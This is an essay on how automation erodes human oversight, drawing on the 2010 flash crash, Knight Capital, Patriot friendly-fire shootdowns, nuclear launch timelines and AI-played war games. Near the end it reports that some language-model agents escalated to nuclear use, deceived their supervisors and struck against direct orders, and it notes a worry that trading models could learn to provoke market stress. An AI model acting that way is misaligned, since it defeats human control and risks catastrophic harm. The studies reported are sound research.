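# Growing reliance on AI for decisions and the loss of human oversight

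## Stock markets after the 2010 flash crash

Stock exchanges let computers control the timing of their decisions earlier than almost any other institution, so they offer one of the longest records of the effects. During the 1990s and 2000s, trading moved from people on exchange floors to electronic order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy and sell that a computer matches by price and order of arrival. If two traders want the same offer, the faster one gets it, so firms began competing on speed. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) describes a transatlantic cable being laid to save 5 milliseconds on messages between American and British traders, and a new chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds. This pace came from competition between firms rather than a decision by any exchange or regulator.

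Most of these trading programs followed fixed rules that a person had written and could read, and were not AI in the present sense. Because nobody can blame an opaque model for what went wrong, stock trading is a fairly clean test of one way in which reliance on machines might reinforce itself. This is the speed mechanism, in which machines make events move so fast that only machines can respond in time.

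### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of American shares and stock-index futures plunged and then mostly recovered within little more than half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated this flash crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists preliminary findings after twelve days, full findings on 30 September 2010, and recommendations the following February. The full findings' account of the crash starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A contract was worth about $50,000, and all E-mini trading took place on one electronic platform at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

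Prices were already swinging more than usual that day, and there were fewer and fewer buyers. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who had worked on the inquiry, told an industry conference in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that traders had standing orders to buy about 100,000 contracts in the morning but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. It left the selling to a program whose only target was 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of the trading records, quotes the regulators' remark that the program did this "without regard to price or time."

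The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell all day and hold very little at any moment. Once they held as much as they were willing to, they sold, largely to each other. The joint report found that in the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program counted these trades as ordinary volume, so it sold more as they traded more among themselves. The result was a self-reinforcing loop made up of simple rules, each working as its designers intended.

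By 2:40 the standing buy orders had fallen to 15,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 there were fewer than 1,050, and the price had dropped about 5 percent in five minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading. The exchange's software stops executing trades when a cascade of orders is about to carry the price outside a set range, which at that time was 6 index points in either direction. For the E-mini the pause lasts five seconds, during which traders can enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new opening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to climb, while the fund's program went on selling the rest of its contracts.

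Individual shares crashed a few minutes later, and people played a larger part in that crash. SEC teams interviewed traders over the summer. Berman reported that, according to the traders, prices had moved so fast that firms hit their own risk limits and staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. The teams had expected to hear about technical faults in the links between exchanges. Firms could not trade on wrong prices and did not much want to trade if the prices were real, so they cut back or stopped altogether. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, fell 23 percent, and in the next minute nobody placed the $25 million or so in buy orders that Berman thought would have held the price there. The fall reached 36 percent before the price rose by more than a quarter within five minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300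 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

People were able to intervene on 6 May, and they switched off many of the machines trading shares. Those firms did what the supervisor of an automated system should do on seeing something he does not understand. This was prudent for each firm, but their combined withdrawal removed the buyers from the market. The word "flash" has since spread to other fields (military writers speak of a "flash war"), where it usually suggests machines running out of control while people look on, unlike what happened in the share market that day.

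### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that the fund's sell order set off the crash. Berman himself raised the obvious objection that about half of the order went through after 2:45, while the price was rising. If the selling caused the fall, more of it should have stopped the recovery. The CFTC answered that the order worked indirectly, by changing what other traders did, and that the effect took some minutes to spread. This explanation is plausible, but it is harder to refute than the claim that the selling directly pushed the price down.

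Other researchers dispute the facts about the order. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that traded at once against a waiting buyer. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade that way. They emphasize a possible breakdown of the arbitrage that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund that tracks the same index. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still unsettled.

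The longest argument has been about the high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an early version of the same study, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but did make the volatility worse. The published version is more careful. It sorts over 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash and picks out the sixteen most active of those that bought and sold all day without building up a position. It then measures, second by second, how changes in the holdings of these sixteen related to changes in price. That relation hardly shifted while the price was collapsing, although the slower intermediaries did change their pattern.

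In the minutes before the low, long-term sellers outsold long-term buyers by about 30,000 contracts, far more than the fast traders would absorb. The sixteen fast accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. The fast traders made their money by reaching old prices before slower traders could withdraw them, not by waiting for buyers to return. On ordinary days they accounted for about 34 percent of the purchases that took up a standing offer, but for 58 percent of the last hundred contracts before the price ticked up and only 15 percent of the first hundred after it. Shortly before the five-second pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

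So the two versions of the study are compatible, because a trading pattern can be the same as on Monday and still do harm on Thursday, when the buyers have gone. This is worse for human oversight than a malfunction would have been, because someone watching any one of the sixteen accounts would have found nothing unusual. The fault lay in how the programs combined, which no firm could see. The regulators eventually could, but they needed a few weeks to assemble the E-mini records and three months to assemble those of the share markets. People who knew the share data warned them that nobody could reconstruct trading to the millisecond. The regulators mostly studied share trading minute by minute, which Berman thought was enough for their purpose.

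### Price jumps too fast for anyone to react

Johnson and colleagues searched price records from several exchanges for 2006 to 2011, looking for smaller versions of the 6 May crash. They counted an event whenever a share's price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing and moved by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, an average of more than a dozen per trading day. Two of the cases they illustrate were over in 25 milliseconds.

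By their estimate, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act on it. They found that price moves lasting longer than a second follow a power law, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a fixed ratio. Researchers had long found the same pattern in slower price movements. It breaks down when the sample includes moves shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

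They offer a model of why prices should swing more in the second kind of market. Suppose *N* traders each look at the last *m* price moves, up or down, and choose among strategies for responding to them. The model contains 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. When that number exceeds *N*, few traders share a strategy, their errors partly cancel, and the typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of *N*. A program that must act in milliseconds has time to consider only a few past moves, so *m* is small and there are fewer strategies than traders. Many traders then use the same strategy, even without bad intentions or faulty code, and swings grow in proportion to *N*. Four times as many traders would roughly double the swings in the first market and quadruple them in the second.

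The count is solid, but the events could have other explanations. Johnson and colleagues did not know who made the trades, and they say they might need that information to distinguish their explanation from others. A person can also cause a very short event, because a large order sent into a thin order book can run through ten price levels in an instant. An earlier study traced 60 percent of such events in 2007 and 2008 to a single large order. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extends that study to later years.

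Henrichs and colleagues applied the same threshold to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on one day, 28 January, including 444 in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against a share rush to buy it back. Without that day, the increase is smaller but the number still nearly doubles, though two years are too few to establish a trend. The gap between the best buying and selling prices also widened before the jumps, which suggests a brief shortage of standing orders. In their view, it makes no difference whether a person or a program cancelled those orders. This counts against the idea that machines reacting to one another produce most of the jumps, and against the more dramatic interpretation of Johnson's figures.

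The two studies agree that a person could not have checked anything in time, whoever was responsible. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots the delay between a trade on one exchange and its appearance in the system-wide record, and shows successive trades appearing in waves, several of them at the same instant. Even someone who could react fast enough would therefore have seen an inaccurate picture of the market. Most of these price jumps are small, and a long-term investor may never notice one.

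### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The slower disaster at Knight Capital is better evidence of what people can do when they are present and trying. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC described what happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, that split a customer's order into many small ones. A counter had originally stopped the function once the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code also reused the flag that activated the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the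 eighth server and activated the old function, which began sending orders with no counter to stop it.

Knight's trading system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, close to 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion worth. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault went undetected.

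Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account almost as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no alarms, and was not connected to the software that sent the orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected stray trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from. The technology team searched for the cause while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set the old function running on those servers as well.

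Speed only partly explains why Knight's staff failed to stop the system. They had forty-five minutes and the authority to disconnect it, but no procedure for when to disconnect a system they did not understand, so they tried to understand it first. The firm had better chances to catch the problem before trading began. A second technician could have compared the eight servers at any time in the days before. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's own software sent staff 97 e-mails naming the disabled function. Nobody had set these messages up as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Meaningful oversight requires information, time, skill and the authority to change a decision before it takes effect. The firm had each of these at some point that week, but never all of them together once trading began.

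### Halts, price bands and limits on orders

Two weeks after the flash crash, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, testified that the agency was working with the exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The first rule paused trading in a share for a few minutes if its price had moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013, price bands replaced that rule. They prevent a share from trading more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5 percent for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

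Market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, began after the 1987 crash, but their threshold was so high that the fall on 6 May 2010 did not trigger one. Since 2013, all share trading stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, stops for another fifteen if the fall reaches 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. Falls in the index triggered the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

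The SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have controls, placed between their systems and the exchange, that block orders beyond preset limits on price, size or the firm's own capital. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, for $12 million (SEC, 2013). After the Knight incident, exchanges began to offer kill switches, which cancel all of a firm's open orders and refuse new ones.

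Nearly all of these safeguards are fixed rules because a human official would be too slow to judge the situation. The last thousand buy orders in the E-mini would have gone before an official had picked up the telephone. Berman gave another reason. On 6 May many firms had their own pauses, which began at different times and worked in different ways, and he compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits. A single rule that binds everyone at the same moment avoids this. A fixed rule can also work before anyone knows what is wrong, as the five-second stop did. A limit connected to Knight's order system would have done the same.

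On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, many of them in the first hour or so of trading, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while trading in the shares it held was halted. Berman had said in 2010 that the bands treat "only the symptom." The bands also do not stop price moves smaller than their threshold. Many of the 0.8 percent jumps that Henrichs and colleagues counted in 2014 and 2021 came soon after the 9:30 opening, with the bands in force, and many others came after the 4:00 close, when the bands do not apply.

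For individual trades, the trading halts limit the damage but don't restore human oversight, because no one approves each trade or could. The longer halts do give people time to act. Fifteen minutes is enough for a person to make a phone call, check a price against another source, and decide to return as a buyer. The five-second halt only gives other programs time to send in orders. People still have real control, though much less than if they oversaw the decisions themselves. They set the thresholds in calm conditions and can revise them afterwards, as they did in 2013, and exchanges can undo some of the result by canceling trades.

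The brakes are automatic, but they follow a simple rule and don't use AI. An official can read the rule, test it and say in advance what it will do. Regulators dealt with fast trading programs by using a much simpler one, which counts against the idea that only more and cleverer machines can govern fast ones.

### Learning systems, and AI for the supervisors

That answer may also depend on the programs being simple. Henrichs and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms traded 92 percent of the volume in American shares by 2019. That figure includes both twenty-year-old rules for splitting up orders and models that learned to trade by themselves, and nobody publishes a reliable breakdown. Indirect evidence suggests a shift towards learning systems. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund found that the share of algorithmic-trading patent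 applications with AI content rose from 19 percent in 2017 to more than half in every year since 2020. But when the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024, the firms described only 2 percent of their uses of AI as fully autonomous.

Central banks worry that such systems will act alike. If many firms buy their models from a few suppliers and train them on the same history, the models may all sell at once. The IMF pointed out that some AI-run funds already turn over their holdings about once a month, while an ordinary actively managed share fund takes more than a year, and that some of the AI-run funds traded even more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about. Johnson's model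 gives the worry about similar systems a precise form, because a shortage of different strategies is what makes its swings grow with *N*. But strategies are few in that model because fast programs must be crude, and a learning system that can use far more information might just as well make them more varied. No crisis has yet tested which effect is stronger.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) and related essays, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that a bank in a crisis has to choose between staying in the market and getting out first, and that the right choice depends on what the other banks will do. AI can work that out much faster than a committee. If a bank's AI predicts that the others will stay, the bank stays too, and the crisis may never happen. If it predicts that they will run, a collapse that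 used to take days or weeks might take minutes or hours, too fast for the officials who now meet over a weekend to arrange emergency loans. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore recommend that the authorities build their own AI, connect it to the AI of private firms to test how those systems would respond to a given shock, and prepare lending facilities that open automatically when stress passes a set point.

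These measures differ in how much they need AI, though together they look like the clearest case in finance of AI being needed to manage AI. A lending facility that opens at a preset point works like a circuit breaker that supplies money, and it needs no AI. Supervisors' and firms' systems would exchange questions before a crisis, leaving officials time to read the answers and argue about them. This exchange would make supervisors more dependent on AI, since they could hardly put thousands of scenarios to thousands of models by hand, but it would also show them how firms' programs behave in combination, which the 2010 inquiry could not see. AI would manage AI without human involvement only if the authorities' AI decided, during a crisis, whom to lend to and on what terms.

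A simple rule like the stock market's circuit breaker may not be enough to stop a run in which banks stop lending to one another. Stock trades pass through a few exchanges, which can halt them, but much of finance has no such central point. Banks lend to one another through thousands of private contracts, and no one can halt those for five seconds. A halt also cannot supply cash. If AI does make such runs much faster, there is a serious case for a supervisor that can judge at the same speed, despite the good record of circuit breakers in share trading.

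Danielsson himself gave the strongest reason for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022), written with Robert Macrae and Uthemann. They argued that AI performs worst on dangers that have no precedent in its data, and severe crises are rare and seldom alike. A supervisor's AI would handle routine work well for years, and officials would learn to trust it on that record, which is a poor guide to how it would do in a panic. Traders could also study it and look for ways to set it off. A false alarm in the E-mini pauses trading for only five seconds before an auction reopens the market, but a central bank that has lent billions on a false alarm has to get the money back.

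## Missile defence and nuclear launch decisions

In missile defence, the speed of the enemy's weapon limits how long a defender has to decide. On 6 May 2010, stock exchanges could pause trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards because they ran the market, but a defender cannot pause or undo a missile attack. Armies therefore began giving computers a role in firing decisions decades ago. Patriot, a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers that entered service in 1984, is an unusually well-documented example. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and several inquiries examined what the crews had known and how long they had had to decide.

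### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's computer classifies objects the radar detects by their flight path and other traits, such as whether they answer a coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of firing. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is on the loop.

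Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting a salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot defends lower, busier airspace, and Hawley's early studies found that the logic handled unusual or ambiguous cases too poorly for that job. At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

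In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks of automation in air defence, but his arguments had no effect.

During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The battery's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

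### The shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

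The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them.

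Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different periods, for example the whole time the track was on the screen and only the last stage before firing. A minute might have been long enough to call the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds allows little more than another look at the icon.

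After the Tornado was shot down, commanders added a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only meant to prepare, but with the computers in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher did so. The interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. The human check failed because the director did not know, or did not remember, that the system would fire once a launcher was ready.

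An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight.

### What crews had learned to trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and certainly stopped eight of them. In the same thirty days, American Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in that time, so the loss rate was about one in 20,000 flights. But there were so few enemy missiles to fire at that the two aircraft made up 18 percent of the eleven American engagements. Even though the computer hardly ever mistook an aircraft for a missile, a crew would therefore have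 been wrong to trust every instruction to fire.

The board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 account quotes a description of the prevailing culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Field tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it saw, but the crews' training, which consisted mostly of drills, never covered this. Hawley diagnoses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence, though he puts most of the blame on those who designed the system and trained its crews.

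Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that Patriot officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air "have atrophied." Automation may have contributed to this loss of skill, but so did the Army's choice of what to teach.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that almost always works, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

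*Machine Failing* points to an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the requirements at the start, and soldiers get to try the system only near the end, when changing it costs too much. Hawley said of an early Patriot control panel, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings," but the Army fielded it anyway. If this explanation is right, faster missiles were only part of the problem, and some of the same mistakes would have happened even at a slower pace. The missing IFF codes and radio equipment also suggest that speed was not the only cause.

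### Taking the decision back

After the second shootdown the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This returned the decision to people but removed most of the protection, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to shoot down. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

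The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army rewrote much of the software and tried out a coordination centre at battalion headquarters, so the decision would no longer rest with two people in a van. In the field test, Hawley saw friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 and many of the same human errors. He also complained that developers kept responding to classification errors with more technology, including more AI, without making the machine and its crew reliable together.

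By 2017 the Army had accepted that the computer could be wrong, and crews were learning how to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system." He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, however, because a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

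### From warning to launch

A warning of nuclear attack leaves minutes rather than seconds to decide on a response, and in the United States only the president can order a launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, sets out the steps in that decision during a Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
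|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–17 | The president decides; ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–20 | The Pentagon verifies the president's identity and sends the launch order |
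| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On this timeline, the president has seven minutes at most. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, an arms control scholar, estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates depend on how long officers need to confirm that an attack is real and how long the order takes to carry out. In Blair's account, the president begins deliberating before radars have confirmed what the satellites detected. Senior advisers may not join the call in time, and those who do speak only if the president asks for their views.

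Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, object to accounts of launch decisions in which each step leads automatically to the next. A president can always wait or decline to launch. Officers treat a warning as a viable threat only after two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, both detect the apparent attack. Human analysts also consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation.

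### Stanislav Petrov and other false alarms

In 1983 a Soviet officer had to judge whether a warning of an American missile attack was real. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, presents the case as a test of what a person adds to a warning system. On 1 September the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, its new satellite warning system, Oko, reported one American missile launch, then four more.

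Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and might be faulty. He also thought it odd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, since he expected a surprise attack to be enormous. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later put the chance that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile engines. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in both accounts he did not pass on the computer's report as a real attack.

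Petrov had what oversight requires: a second source of information, some time, knowledge of the system's weaknesses, and a position from which his judgement counted. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and it is uncertain what the Soviet leadership would then have done. The incident is also not a clear case of human judgement beating a machine. The radars detected nothing, so a fixed rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would also have rejected the alarm. Petrov's suspicion of an attack with only five missiles would be harder to write into a rule in advance.

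American systems have produced false alarms too. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario into the live warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip falsely indicated a Soviet attack. Chambers and colleagues point out that people caught every such error before the president had to decide whether to launch. That is reassuring evidence that the checks work, but there are few cases. Chambers and colleagues worry more about a decision in the middle of a war, when the enemy may already have damaged some of the sensors.

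### Shorter warning, and forces that can wait

The president's time to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect the attack and launch a response. On Blair's timeline, the first warheads land after 27 minutes. Detecting the attack and briefing the president takes about ten minutes, and getting missiles out of their silos after the decision takes another ten, which leaves about seven minutes to decide. If a missile arrived in fifteen minutes, the president would have no time to decide, because the other steps alone take about twenty. Governments can deal with this time pressure by speeding up the technical steps, by deciding in advance what they will do, or by letting a machine decide.

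Military planners worried about short warning times long before modern AI. The National Security Archive (2019) published part of a 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet missiles launched from submarines against American silos. Today the concern is more often about cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons that sensors may detect late. In 2019, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, addressed this concern by proposing an automated, AI-based system for responding to a nuclear attack.

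But the president needs to decide within seven minutes only if waiting would leave the country unable to retaliate. Missiles in silos cannot move, but submarines at sea are very hard to find and bombers can disperse. Chambers and colleagues argue that if an enemy attacked only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles as well as its submarines and bombers, and little reason to hurry. They think the president would be under great pressure to decide quickly only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. In Blair's timeline, the submarines start firing only after the first Russian warheads have landed.

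Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current US policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and respond with the forces that remain. Submarines can be among those forces, so they give people time to find out what has happened, somewhat as a trading halt does. Waiting does almost no harm if the alarm is false, but if the attack is real, the losses would be dreadful, because submarines do nothing to stop the incoming warheads.

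This remedy has weaknesses. Surviving submarines are of little use if an attack has killed the president or cut the lines of command, and fear of that could push a president to act early. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the American command network consists of about 250 systems, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. A dramatic improvement in tracking could also expose the submarines. Chambers and colleagues want better protection for both the forces and the network, but they would keep the option of a prompt launch. They argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if it cannot be sure of catching American missiles in their silos. Keeping that option for deterrence means accepting some risk of a hurried mistake.

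AI may influence the president's decision without making it. According to Dumbacher, most upgrades to American nuclear systems replace analogue equipment with digital, and AI is likely to be used in planning, early warning and combining intelligence. She sees inaccurate information as the main danger and notes that good data for training an early-warning model is hard to find. In September 2026, news broke that a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship had brought American forces close to boarding it. A president with seven minutes to decide might have full authority over the launch but no independent way to check the information behind the decision.

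### Flash war

Scharre uses the term "flash war", modelled on the 2010 stock market flash crash, for a conflict in which automated forces on two sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before leaders understand what began it. Each side fears that a slower force will lose, so it gives its machines more freedom to respond. It can test them in its own exercises but not against the enemy's software, which is secret. A small error or accidental shot could then set off a series of responses that neither government intended. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but no similar body can halt a war or reverse its results.

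The F/A-18 shootdown showed one part of this on a small scale, when an order to get ready turned into a launch. But it involved only one side's machines, and nobody shot back. Ships and aircraft also need minutes or hours to reach a fight, whereas trading programs can react to each other in milliseconds. A government can require a person to approve the first shot. The danger seems greatest where armed machines already operate close together and commanders have authorized them to return fire.

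Some strategists think that weapons no one can call back could deter an enemy because humans have given up control of them. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who imagined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with autonomous American ships enforcing the blockade. If Soviet leaders knew that the ships would automatically fire on any vessel that crossed the line, responsibility for starting a war would fall on them, and they might be more likely to turn back. But Horowitz points out that the Soviets could not tell how the Americans had programmed the ships and might take the warning for a bluff. A software fault could also start the war that the ships were meant to prevent.

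### War games with people and with language models

No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a game in which people played the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future where autonomous forces were common. To signal resolve, the players changed how much freedom their machines had, and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game cannot show how likely this is, but it gives an example of the process Scharre had described, with people in charge on every side.

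*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two more recent games in which language models play the leaders. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five models to act as decision-makers for rival countries, while another model described the consequences of each move. The models could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

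Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with twelve later models. Some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a direct order. Models that reasoned at greater length were no safer.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play nuclear-armed rivals against each other in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, although full-scale nuclear attack was rare, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. That result is the most relevant to warning times, because it suggests that time pressure can change a model's choices as well as a person's. Newer models have since replaced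 all three.

War games played by AI models can show how a given model tends to act under a given set of instructions, and unlike games with generals, they can be repeated thousands of times. They do not measure the probability of war. The researcher chooses the crisis and the permitted actions, and including nuclear strikes among those actions encourages their use. The model also faces no real consequences and may treat the exercise as fiction. The results are still a good reason not to give a model authority to launch nuclear weapons, because even a rare failure would be intolerable. They are less relevant to a model that only summarises intelligence for a person, and few governments propose giving models a larger role in nuclear decisions.

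### Commitments to human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment while in government, says it echoes existing American policy. The commitment is a political statement rather than a treaty. It covers the decision to launch but sets no rules for AI that might supply the warning or rank the options.

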